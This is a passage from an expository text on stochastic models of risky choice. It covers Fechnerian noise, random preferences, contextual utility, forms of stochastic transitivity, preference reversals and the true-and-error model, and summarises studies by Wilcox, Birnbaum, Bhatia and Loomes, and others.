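Here the choice probability depends only on the ratio of the two values. Scaling divides both values by four, so their ratio and the choice probability stay unchanged. This is still Fechnerian noise, applied to the logarithms of the values. Assuming Fechnerian noise and expected utility therefore doesn't determine how choice probabilities should change when gambles are scaled down.

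### Transitivity for probabilities

Transitivity is a rule about preferences, so researchers need a version of it for choice probabilities. Several exist, and the same person's choices can satisfy one and violate another.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are at least one half, p(x,z) is too. It amounts to saying that a person's majority choices form a ranking, which is the standard Tversky used. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(x,z) to be at least as large as the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z). The triangle inequality requires that

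p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1,

whichever way round the three options go.

Fechnerian noise with a constant σ implies strong stochastic transitivity. If x is worth at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then the gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z. Since F rises with the gap, p(x,z) can't be lower than p(x,y) or p(y,z). Trembles around a fixed ranking also satisfy the condition, but only with equality, because all three probabilities equal 1 − ε/2.

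The triangle inequality comes from the random preference model. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. If a ranking gains one point for x above y, gains one for y above z, and loses one for x above z, its total can't exceed 1. When a person draws rankings at random, her choice probabilities are averages over those rankings, so P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) can't exceed 1 either.

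An old puzzle about voting shows how far apart these conditions are. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that a majority of voters can prefer x to y, a majority y to z, and a majority z to x, although every voter has a coherent ranking. The same thing can happen inside one person who draws each of three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking, best to worst | x above y | y above z | x above z | Points |
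|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y, z, x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z, x, y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Her two-thirds majorities form a cycle, like those of the adviser who chose meeting places by distance. The cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity and therefore strong stochastic transitivity. Her choice probabilities still satisfy the triangle inequality, because she never holds an intransitive preference, and they fall exactly on its boundary.

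It is also the most extreme cycle that shifting rankings can produce. Since p(z,x) is 1 − p(x,z), the triangle inequality is equivalent to requiring that p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(z,x) sum to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two-thirds. For the academic with the stable cycle, they sum to 2.7, which violates the inequality.

A person can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the triangle inequality. The other adviser did this with her probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70%, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Someone who satisfies strong stochastic transitivity can't break the triangle inequality, because subtracting the largest of the three probabilities leaves at most the smaller of the other two.

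Random preferences can produce a cycle in majority choices only if tastes are quite varied. Suppose that only the chooser's risk aversion, r, changes, and that x is safer than y and y is safer than z. For each pair, she chooses the safer option when r is above some cut-off, so she chooses it more than half the time if her median r is above that cut-off. Her majority choices therefore match those of someone who always has that median r, so they are transitive.

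Strong stochastic transitivity usually fails even in this simple case. When r is above the cut-offs for both x against y and y against z, she ranks x above y above z. When r is below both, her ranking is reversed, so the cut-off for x against z lies between the other two. If she takes x over y 60% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, she will take x over z between 60% and 90% of the time. With constant Fechnerian noise, she would take x over z at least 90% of the time. An experimenter could use three lotteries like these to tell the models apart.

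### Two meanings of "random utility"

Economists often call both of these models "random utility", which has caused a good deal of confusion. In the general random utility model, each option x has a fixed value v(x) and a random part e(x), and

p(x,y) = the probability that v(x) + e(x) is greater than v(y) + e(y).

Many applied papers assume that the random parts are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption reduces the general model to a Fechnerian noise model, which implies strong stochastic transitivity. Without it, the random parts can depend on each other in any way, and the model covers every mixture of rankings, including the voting cycle.

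The two-thirds majorities in the voting cycle come entirely from correlation between the utilities. If the best option in each ranking has a utility of 3, the middle one 2 and the worst one 1, then across the three rankings x has a utility of 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and so do y and z. If the chooser drew these utilities independently and broke ties with a coin, she would pick each option half the time against any other. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out only the independent version of random utility, so when a paper reports that a person's choices "violate random utility", readers need to know which version it means.

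### When more risk-averse people take more risks

An even chance of $50 or $40 is safer than an even chance of $90 or $10. With the utility function used here, anyone whose r is above about 0.26 prefers the safer gamble. One would expect a model to predict that more risk-averse people choose the safer gamble more often.

The table compares three models. The column for constant noise uses logit noise with σ = 1.

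| r | Gap in expected utility | Constant noise | Contextual utility | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With constant noise, the probability of choosing the safer gamble rises to about 0.68 as risk aversion (r) increases, then falls back towards 0.5. A very cautious person with r = 2 chooses the riskier gamble nearly half the time.

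The problem arises because the unit of utility is arbitrary but noise has a definite size, so the unit matters once a researcher adds noise. As r rises, this formula brings the utilities of large prizes closer together. At r = 2, the utility gap between the gambles is only 0.03, far smaller than the noise, which has a scale of 1.

Models that add independent noise to standard utility functions can predict that more risk-averse people are more likely to choose the riskier of two gambles. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, pointed out this problem for gambles in which the riskier option spreads out the safer one's payouts without changing their average. He also tried several other ways of writing the utility function, including one that fixes the range of utilities across the whole experiment, but none solved the problem. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic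 Choice Models*, proved much more generally that in these models, for every pair of gambles that differ in risk, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which more risk-averse people are more likely to choose the riskier gamble.

In one example, people choose between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 one time in ten and $1 otherwise. The reversal starts at r = 0.75, an ordinary level of risk aversion. Raising the payouts makes it start at an even lower r.

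This makes risk aversion hard to estimate in two ways. Someone who picks the safer gamble in the table 60% of the time could have an r of either 1 or about 0.33. And with this much noise, no r produces a rate as high as 90%. Estimates for cautious people will therefore tend to be too low. When Apesteguia and Ballester analysed choices by 253 people from an earlier experiment, the average r was 0.66 under the model with constant noise and 0.75 under the model with randomly varying risk aversion. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

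Letting σ differ between people might avoid this problem, but the model would still make an odd prediction when prizes grow. Suppose the person with r = 2 is very precise, with a σ of 0.01, so that she chooses the safer gamble 96% of the time. Multiplying all the prizes by ten shrinks the gap in expected utility by a factor of ten, and she now chooses the safer gamble only 58% of the time. Yet a constant r is supposed to mean that her attitude to a gamble doesn't change when all its prizes grow in proportion.

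### Contextual utility

Wilcox's remedy is to measure the gap in value against the range of prizes the chooser is looking at. In contextual utility,

p(x,y) = F((V(x) − V(y)) / (σ × (u(best) − u(worst)))),

where "best" and "worst" are the best and worst prizes in that pair of gambles. A change in the unit of utility affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels out. Multiplying all the prizes by ten has no effect either. The column in the table uses σ = 0.1, and the probabilities now rise with risk aversion as they should.

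The formula has some psychological appeal, because a $5 difference looks bigger when the prizes run from $40 to $50 than when they run from $0 to $1,000. It also works well for the choice between 98 and 103 tokens. The gap between two sure amounts is the whole range, so the fraction takes its largest possible value and the formula predicts that the chooser will hardly ever make a mistake.

Contextual utility still predicts some implausible errors. An even chance of $100 or nothing dominates an even chance of $99 or nothing, and almost anyone would notice. But the difference in average payoff is tiny relative to the $100 range of prizes, so with σ = 0.1 the model predicts that a chooser who cares only about average payoffs would take the worse gamble 49% of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester add that contextual utility is only guaranteed to respect risk aversion when a pair of gambles involves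 no more than three different prizes. The example in the table has four, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the model does respect risk aversion there.

Contextual utility can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, because the noise varies from pair to pair. For example, the same chooser might face pairs drawn from $51 for certain, $50 for certain, and an even chance of $98 or nothing, which is worth $49 on average. She takes $51 over $50 practically every time, but she takes $50 over the gamble 53% of the time and $51 over the gamble 55% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to take $51 over the gamble practically every time too. Most people would probably agree with contextual utility here, since $51 is obviously better than $50 but either is much harder to compare with a gamble.

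For the random preferences column, the chooser's r is assumed to follow a logistic distribution centred on the stated level, with a scale of 0.5. She takes the safer gamble whenever her r at that moment is above 0.26. Raising her typical r always makes this more likely, so the problem does not arise. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random parameters for this reason.

### Which model fits the data?

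Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared the main models using data from two groups of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between lotteries. They combined each model of randomness with expected utility theory and with rank-dependent utility, which replaces the probabilities in expected utility with decision weights. For example, a person might weight a 1% chance of the best prize as if it were 5%.

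The model that combined random preferences, rank-dependent utility and an added tremble fitted best. As people gained experience, they trembled less often and their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. This fits with the learning observed by Hey and by Dohmen and Gerasimou, and it suggests that a short experiment can overstate both errors and violations. A researcher who assumes a constant error rate throughout a session may also mistake people's early confusion for part of their preferences.

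Wilcox reached a different conclusion using data from Hey and Orme's experiment. Contextual utility fitted those data better than both random preferences and Fechnerian noise with a constant σ, and its advantage was clearest in predicting choices that hadn't been used to estimate the model. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden could not have tested contextual utility, because it had not been proposed yet. The two studies also used different lotteries, and a model that does well on one set may do badly on another. Both results count against constant Fechnerian noise, but neither settles which model is right in general.

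Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, show that the choice of error model can completely change the estimated preferences. Their data came from 84 students in Greece, who each made 20 choices between a safer lottery with two similar prizes, such as €2 and €1.60, and a riskier one with two very different prizes, such as €3.85 and €0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize rose from 10% to 100%.

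Each model was tested on every student in turn, by estimating it from all the other students and using it to predict that student's choices. The scores below are log-likelihoods, which are closer to zero when a model gave higher probabilities to the choices the students made. All three error models use the logit function.

| Error model | r with expected utility | r with rank-dependent utility | Score with expected utility | Score with rank-dependent utility |
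|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Fechnerian noise | 0.68 | 0.64 | −748 | −748 |
| Contextual utility | 0.60 | −0.02 | −729 | −716 |
| Luce's ratio formula | 0.60 | −0.50 | −760 | −707 |

The estimate of r hardly depends on the error model under expected utility, but under rank-dependent utility it ranges from clearly positive to clearly negative. Drichoutis and Lusk describe the negative estimate as risk-seeking, but in rank-dependent utility the decision weights also affect how willing people are to take risks, so r alone doesn't capture their whole attitude to risk. The students' choices are the same in every row, and the models differ in how much of those choices they explain by utilities and how much by weights.

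The scores are more troubling, because researchers use comparisons like these to decide whether people violate expected utility theory. With constant Fechnerian noise, adding probability distortion to the model does not improve its predictions, and the estimated weights are close to the true probabilities. With Luce's formula, the same change improves the score by 53 points. A researcher who tried only constant Fechnerian noise would report that these students obeyed expected utility theory with some noise, while one who tried only Luce's formula would report a large, systematic violation.

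The fit gives some reason to prefer the second report, since constant Fechnerian noise predicted worse than either alternative once the model allowed for decision weights. The best score, −706, came from a model with contextual utility in which some choices follow expected utility theory and others follow rank-dependent utility. But that model beat Luce's formula with rank-dependent utility by less than two points, and the two models describe quite different preferences.

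## Can noise look like a systematic bias?

Random errors can create a lopsided pattern in people's answers that doesn't come from their preferences, because errors cancel out only when they are equally common in both directions. Suppose that 90 of 100 people prefer A to B, and that everyone picks the wrong option one time in ten. Nine of the people who prefer A will pick B by mistake, and only one of the people who prefer B will pick A. A ends up with 82 choices instead of 90, and a larger sample won't bring its share any closer to 90%.

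Here the errors only shrink a majority. When researchers compare two kinds of question with different error rates, errors can also produce an apparent violation of the axioms.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a typical preference reversal experiment, people choose between a safer bet, such as a 97% chance of £8, and a riskier one, such as a 31% chance of £32. They also price each bet separately. Many people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, which researchers call a standard reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, is much rarer. Economists have usually taken this imbalance as proof that reversals are systematic, because they assumed noise would produce both kinds equally often.

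Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who discovered the phenomenon, wrote down an error model in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) that shows why the assumption is wrong. Let a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet. People choose the bet they like less with probability r, and they give it the higher price with probability s. A reversal happens whenever someone makes exactly one of these two errors, so

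standard reversals = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

opposite reversals = (1 − p)(1 − r)s + pr(1 − s).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(2p − 1) × [(1 − r)s − r(1 − s)] = (2p − 1)(s − r).

The two kinds of reversal are equally common only if people split evenly between the bets or make errors equally often in both tasks. Pricing may well be the noisier task, since the ranking depends on two prices and either could be wrong. If p = 0.7, r = 0.1 and s = 0.4, standard reversals make up 27% of cases and opposite reversals 15%. Error alone produces this gap of 12 percentage points, because everyone in the model has a single coherent preference.

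The model can't produce every imbalance, though. As long as errors are less common than correct answers, a majority will choose the bet that most people prefer, and a majority will price it higher. With the numbers above, people choose the safer bet in 66% of cases and price it higher in 54%. If a majority chooses the safer bet but a majority prices the riskier one higher, this kind of error can't fully explain the results.

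Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected their own model, but tested it only assuming that p was one half. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, estimated p, r and s from their data. For the largest group, with 1,038 sets of answers, the best estimates were p = 0.12, r = 0.46 and s = 0. The model didn't fit even with these strange values, which would mean that nearly everyone preferred the riskier bet, chose almost at random, and never got the prices the wrong way round.

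The error model did better in an auction experiment that Braga had run with Chris Starmer, in which people priced the bets by bidding to sell them. After five rounds of one type of auction, there were 16 standard reversals and 15 opposite ones, and the model fitted perfectly with error rates of 25% for choices and 21% for prices. In another type of auction, there were 30 standard reversals and seven opposite ones. The model could come close to that result only if people made 86% of their choices at random.

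### Prices that can only be wrong in one direction

Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that someone who prefers the safer bet is as likely to price the bets in the wrong order as someone who prefers the riskier bet. Braga points out that this is doubtful, because the prizes limit how wrong a price can be. Suppose someone isn't paying attention and names a random price between zero and the prize for each bet. Three times out of four, the price for the riskier bet will be above £8, the most the safer bet can pay. The rest of the time, either price is equally likely to be higher. So the riskier bet gets the higher price 87.5% of the time. If this person also chooses at random, standard reversals will be seven times as common as opposite ones, even though the answers don't reflect any preference.

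Occasional lapses also cause more errors in one direction than the other. Someone who values the safer bet at £7 and the riskier one at £6, but names a random price one time in ten, will rank the prices wrongly about 15% of the time. If her values were the other way round, she would do so only 3% of the time.

Braga doubts that many people name prices so haphazardly, and expects most pricing errors to be smaller and more evenly spread around the true value. That seems reasonable, but he didn't fit a model with lopsided pricing errors. Such a model would have at least six unknowns, and each experiment supplies only three independent frequencies. His rejection of the original error model therefore doesn't show how much lopsided errors contribute.

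### Shifting tastes and reversals

Random preferences can produce reversals without any mistakes. When someone chooses between two bets, she judges both by her tastes at that moment, but she prices them at different moments. Suppose that half the time she values the safer bet at £1 and the riskier one at £2, and the other half she values them at £3 and £4. She always chooses the riskier bet, but a quarter of the time she will price the safer bet at £3 and the riskier one at £2.

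Braga worked out how far choices and prices can disagree in this way if the person obeys expected utility theory at every moment. Someone who chooses the safer bet half the time could price it above the riskier one anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% of the time. The usual experimental results fall well within this range, but the extremes require bizarre tastes. To reach 12.5%, she would have to find the safer bet worthless whenever she preferred the riskier one, and otherwise be equally likely to value it at any amount from a penny to the full prize.

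Braga found that choices and prices mostly agreed when variation in risk aversion was more ordinary. For the bets in the best-known experiments, the rate of choosing the safer bet and the rate of pricing it higher differed by less than ten percentage points unless the person chose the safer bet more than three-quarters of the time. He then fitted the model to five sets of results from three well-known studies. It failed in all five once he required people to price the safer bet higher at least 78% as often as they chose it. He concluded that no evidence so far showed that random expected utility could explain preference reversals. This conclusion depends on which tastes count as plausible, and he admits that he has no general theory of that.

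His analysis also undermines a common measure of reversals, which compares the share of safer choices that are reversals with the share of riskier choices that are. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet 20% of the time and, independently, prices it higher 20% of the time. Then 80% of her safer choices are reversals, against 20% of her riskier choices. This looks like a strong bias, even though the two kinds of reversal are equally common, each making up 16% of all her answers.

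Grether and Plott relied on this measure in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) when they reported that paying people for their answers made reversals more common. The rate rose among people who chose the safer bet, but standard reversals became slightly less common as a share of all answers.

### Two kinds of noise together

Reversals involve two different tasks, but noise can also distort the answer to a single question. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) combined random preferences ("preference noise") with Fechnerian noise ("response noise") in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*. Including both makes sense because neither predicts choices involving dominated options well on its own.

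In their first example, someone chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Her utility for an amount z is z^α, so she is risk averse when α is below 1 and cares only about the average payout when α is 1. Her typical α is 0.9, but it varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one choice to the next. The response noise is logistic with σ = 1.

| α at the time | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of taking the gamble |
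|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 3.04 | 95% |

With response noise alone, α would stay at 0.9 and she would take the gamble 43% of the time. With preference noise alone, she would take it 40% of the time, because α is above 1 in 40% of cases. With both, she takes it slightly more than half the time (Bhatia and Loomes report 53%, but calculating directly from their settings gives 52%). A researcher who looked only at her majority choice would call her risk seeking.

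The two kinds of noise have this effect because her bold moods are stronger than her cautious ones. When she feels bold, the gamble looks so much better that response noise rarely changes her choice, but when she feels cautious, the sure $5 looks only a little better, and response noise leads her to gamble about a third of the time. *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2016) explains that the gap in utility is a convex function of α. Raising α therefore widens the gap more than lowering it by the same amount narrows it, so the effects of symmetric noise in α don't average out.

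The direction of the bias depends on how the response noise enters. Suppose someone's α varies between 0.5 and 1.5 and is typically 1, so she is risk neutral on average. With logistic noise of constant size, she takes the gamble about 58% of the time. Under contextual utility, which divides the utility gap by the range of utilities on offer, her preference is stronger when she is cautious than when she is risk seeking. With σ = 0.1, she then takes the gamble about 48% of the time, so she looks slightly risk averse.

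Bhatia and Loomes found larger problems when they tried to recover people's preferences from simulated choices. They simulated people whose typical α ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and had them choose between many pairs of gambles, again with both kinds of noise. Then they estimated α with a model that allowed only for response noise, as many studies do. This model classified people who were risk neutral on average as risk averse, along with some who were mildly risk seeking, with a typical α of 1.1 or 1.2. A model that included both kinds of noise recovered the right values.

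### Apparent probability weighting

Bhatia and Loomes show that the same combination can make people who use the true probabilities on average seem to distort them. They start from a standard formula for the weight a person gives to a probability p,

π(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ).

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, the person gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Psychologists often use this weighting to explain why people tend to prefer a 1% chance of $10 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $9.90 to a 99% chance of $10.

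Now suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and her γ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Her average γ is 1, which doesn't distort probabilities. But when γ is 0.5, she treats the 1% chance as nearly 12%, and when γ is 1.5, she treats it as practically zero. The first distortion adds more than a dollar to the gamble's value, while the second takes away only 10 cents. With logistic response noise of σ = 1, she takes the gamble about 54% of the time. On the other question, she takes the sure $9.90 about 53% of the time. Either kind of noise alone would give an even split on both questions.

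When Bhatia and Loomes estimated γ from simulated choices and ignored preference noise, the estimate was too low at every value they tried. People with a typical γ of 1 therefore appeared to give too much weight to small probabilities. The same noise can produce a common ratio effect in people who, on average, maximise expected value.

These examples show that noise can produce the familiar patterns, but they don't show how much of the evidence it explains. The majorities on the single questions are narrow, and the assumed preference noise is large. A person whose α varies between 0.4 and 1.4 would value an even chance of $10 at anything from $1.77 to $6.10. If preferences varied less, the bias would be smaller. Bhatia and Loomes offer the results as a warning and don't claim that every finding about risk attitudes is an artefact.

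The warning matters most for comparisons between groups. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a man takes the gamble on $10 in 53% of choices and a woman in 47%. If his tastes vary as in the first example and hers are stable, his typical α is about 0.9 and hers about 0.95. He is then more risk averse than she is, even though he takes the gamble more often.

### Pooling different people

Researchers often combine one answer per question from many people and treat the result as if it came from a single noisy chooser. Differences between people then act like random preferences within one person and can produce the same apparent violations.

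*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the pooled data, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% broke this condition.

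One explanation is that some snacks are harder to compare than others. Two chocolate bars may be easy to compare, while a chocolate bar and a fruit snack are not. But the KitKat figures could also come from people who never waver:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
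| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si found that differences between people were enough to explain the choices in every set of three snacks. For three options, the test is the triangle inequality, which any mixture of rankings satisfies, whether the rankings belong to one person or to many. This is a weak test, since two-thirds of randomly generated choice shares would pass. With five snacks, fewer than 5% of random data sets would pass, yet all 6,188 sets did. If everyone had the same preferences but some pairs were harder to compare, the pooled choices should still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. About a quarter of the sets of five didn't, although this condition is easier to meet by chance than the first test. With only 31 people, some of those failures may be sampling error.

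Another part of the experiment gives more direct evidence that tastes differed. Participants compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six others always made the opposite choices. Some comparisons may still have been harder than others, but pooled choices can't show this when differences in taste explain them equally well.

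Si found a similar result outside snack choices, in 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like an original. About 30% of sets of three images broke strong stochastic transitivity, but only 0.1% remained unexplained once the analysis allowed people to differ in how they saw the images.

### When noise hides a violation

Noise can also hide real violations. In Bhatia and Loomes's simulations, people with a typical γ between 1 and 1.15 gave too little weight to small probabilities, but their majority choices suggested that they gave too much. Strongly risk-averse people appeared less risk averse than they were.

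In the error model for preference reversals, too, noise can hide a systematic bias as well as imitate one. If only 30% of people prefer the safer bet and the error rates stay at 10% for choices and 40% for prices, opposite reversals will outnumber standard ones by 12 percentage points. This could roughly cancel a genuine tendency towards standard reversals, and a researcher who saw equal numbers of both would wrongly conclude that the reversals were only noise.

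A stable cycle can disappear in the same way. If the academic with the $500 rule errs on one question in ten, her choices violate the triangle inequality. If she errs on one in three, her choice probabilities around the cycle add up to exactly 2, the maximum under the inequality, and we can't distinguish her from someone who moves between three coherent rankings.

Pooling people's choices can hide a cycle even when errors are rare. If half of a group has one preference cycle and the other half has the reverse, the pooled choices will split evenly on every pair. The pooled choices then satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although everyone in the group has intransitive preferences.

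## How can repeated answers and response times separate error from preference?

A researcher can estimate someone's choice probabilities well by asking the same questions often enough, but she still may not be able to tell whether the person's preferences are transitive. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that a large class of nontransitive choosers behave exactly like transitive choosers with suitable noise.

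In their model, a nontransitive chooser's liking for an option can depend on what else is on offer, and she picks each option in proportion to how strongly she favours it. The proof also needs a monotonicity condition, which implies that improving an option never makes her choose it less often. The transitive chooser gives each option a fixed value v(a), whatever else is on offer, and sets her choice probabilities p(a) to maximise

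the sum of v(a) × p(a) over all options, minus C(p).

Here C is a cost that depends on the probabilities, and it can represent noise or a taste for randomising. For every nontransitive chooser who meets the conditions, some cost function gives a transitive chooser the same choice probabilities.

The academic with the $500 rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. A transitive chooser who values the contracts at 4.4, 2.2 and 0, with logit noise of σ = 1, also picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but picks A over C 99% of the time. Matching the academic's choices with these values requires a cost function that adds 6.6 for picking A when the alternative is C. The theorem allows this added cost because it treats each set of options separately.

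One could fairly object that such a charge is itself an intransitive preference. Choice frequencies also remain useful. The academic's frequencies still violate the triangle inequality, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. But any conclusion about transitivity drawn from frequencies alone always depends on which kinds of noise the researcher is willing to consider. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest collecting data besides choices, such as decision times. Researchers can also learn more from the choices themselves by recording which answers occur together.

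### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his co-authors have developed the true-and-error model, which separates error from preference. It assumes that a person has a true preference on each question, which stays the same within a block of questions, and that she picks the other option with probability e. It also assumes that errors are independent and that e is below one half.

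If she answers the same question twice in a block, her answers differ only when she makes exactly one error, so

reversal rate = 2e(1 − e).

This reversal rate is the same whichever option she prefers, so a researcher can work out how often people make errors without knowing which option they prefer. A reversal rate of 25%, which is typical of the older experiments, implies an error rate of about 14.6%.

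Suppose people answer the two questions of the common ratio effect twice each, with this error rate throughout. Someone who truly prefers the safer option on both questions will show the effect in one round if she errs on the second question only, which has a probability of 0.854 × 0.146, or 0.125. The probability that she shows it in both rounds is 0.125², or about 0.016. Someone whose true preferences show the effect will show it in both rounds if she makes no errors in four answers, which has a probability of about 0.53.

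In a group of 90 coherent people and ten true violators, a single round would produce about 11 false violations and seven real ones. About one coherent person and five true violators would repeat the violation in the second round.

Researchers usually estimate the share of people with each true preference pattern instead of classifying individuals. Two questions, each asked twice, give 16 possible combinations of answers. The model has to fit the frequencies of all 16 with five unknowns, three for the shares of the four true patterns and two for the error rates on the two questions, so the data can contradict it. To test whether a violation is real, researchers set the share of true violators to zero and check whether errors alone can still explain the answers.

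"Error" here includes pressing the wrong button, misreading the problem and momentary swings in preference (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025, *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*). The model separates stable preferences from passing variation, but it can't distinguish a slip from a brief change of mood. It would also treat deliberate switching as error, even if the person switches because she prefers a mixture.

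### Stable violations of dominance

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, applied the model to individuals. They asked 102 students in California to choose between urns of lottery tickets in two sessions a week apart. Most students went through at least ten blocks, and each block contained two versions of a test like this one:

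| Urn | Tickets |
|---|---|
| First | 90 pay $96, 5 pay $14, 5 pay $12 |
| Second | 85 pay $96, 5 pay $90, 10 pay $12 |

The first urn dominates the second. When the tickets in each urn are ranked from best to worst, five of the first urn's tickets pay $96 where the second urn's pay $90, five pay $14 where the second urn's pay $12, and the rest match. Expected utility theory and rank-dependent utility, including its best-known version, cumulative prospect theory, both rule out preferring the second urn. People almost never choose 98 tokens over 103, but dominance is much easier to miss in the urns.

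Birnbaum and Bahra explain their method with two invented people, who each complete 20 blocks:

| | Blocks with two violations | Blocks with one | Blocks with none | Estimated error rate | Double violations expected from error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.34 | 2.3 |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

Jane picks the dominated urn in 33% of her choices and Joe in 30%. But Jane is so inconsistent that errors can account for all her violations. Joe rarely contradicts himself within a block, so four double violations are far too many to be accidents. The model estimates that he truly preferred the dominated urn in about 24% of blocks.

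The real students violated dominance much more often. The median student picked the dominated urn 69% of the time, and the median estimated error rate was only 17%. For 86 of the 102 students, the estimated probability of a true violation was above zero, and for 39 it was 100%. That count of 86 is probably too high, because chance pushes some estimates above zero for people who never truly violate dominance. But 67 students violated dominance in both versions more often than in neither, which points to a true preference for the dominated urn in more than half of the blocks.

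The model fitted seven students poorly. One of them picked the dominated urn in 20 of 21 blocks in one version of the test and in three in the other. The student's choices seem to differ consistently between the two versions, but the analysis treats the versions as equivalent, so it must count the difference as error.

Birnbaum and Bahra also tested a consequence of the independence axiom. In one question, students chose between an urn with three tickets paying $2, $5 and $95 and an urn with three tickets paying $2, $30 and $35. A linked question replaced the $2 ticket in each urn with a $98 ticket. Under expected utility theory, a ticket shared by both urns can't affect the choice. The median student chose the riskier urn 24% of the time when the shared ticket paid $2 and 94% of the time when it paid $98.

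Cumulative prospect theory, with its usual decision weights, allows people to switch only in the opposite direction. Birnbaum had tested similar questions on 124 students, who answered each question once. 32 students switched against the theory and 13 switched as it predicts, but he couldn't tell whether the 13 had different preferences or had made mistakes. The repeated answers from the 102 students largely resolve this, because only one student switched significantly more often in the predicted direction. That student also violated dominance in 30 of 32 tests, which the theory doesn't allow.

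### Are repeated answers independent?

Joe picks the dominated urn 30% of the time in each version of the test. If his answers were independent, he would pick it in both versions in 9% of blocks, but he does so in 20%. The true-and-error model explains this by letting his true preference change between blocks, perhaps because he learned to spot the better urn.

This matters for tests of transitivity such as that of Regenwetter and his co-authors, who treat repeated answers as independent draws with constant probabilities, then check whether the resulting proportions fit a mixture of rankings. These proportions can hide a cycle within one person, just as pooling can hide one in a group. If the academic's cycle runs the other way in half of the blocks, her proportions fit a mixture of rankings perfectly, even though her answers form a cycle in every block. Independent answers with the same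 proportions would form a cycle in only a quarter of the blocks.

Birnbaum devised two tests of independence and reported that Regenwetter's data failed them. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that nobody knew how often the new tests would reject independence when it held. They found that the data passed an established test of independence, and pointed out that Birnbaum had analysed only a third of the data and that his results didn't replicate in the same people's other answers. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, replied that choice proportions can still lead to wrong conclusions, and that his critics had conceded this for his hypothetical examples.

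The failed replication is a good reason to doubt that answers in that experiment depended strongly on each other, but it doesn't show that repeated answers are independent in general. Birnbaum and Bahra tested independence for students who seemed to change their true preferences in the dominance tests. Thirty-four of them produced more double violations than independence implies, and 12 produced fewer. An experimenter who records only the proportions, and not which answers occurred together, can't run this test and has to assume independence.

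### Preferences that change during an experiment

The model for individuals lets true preferences change between blocks but doesn't describe how. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) adds a process in which the parameters behind a person's preferences, such as her risk aversion, drift randomly over time. In this model, someone who is cautious now will probably still be cautious a few questions later, so answers given close together tend to agree. This drift breaks the assumption that preferences stay fixed within a block. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* (Birnbaum and Quan, 2020) simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the assumptions of the true-and-error analysis, and concluded that the analysis is robust to certain violations.

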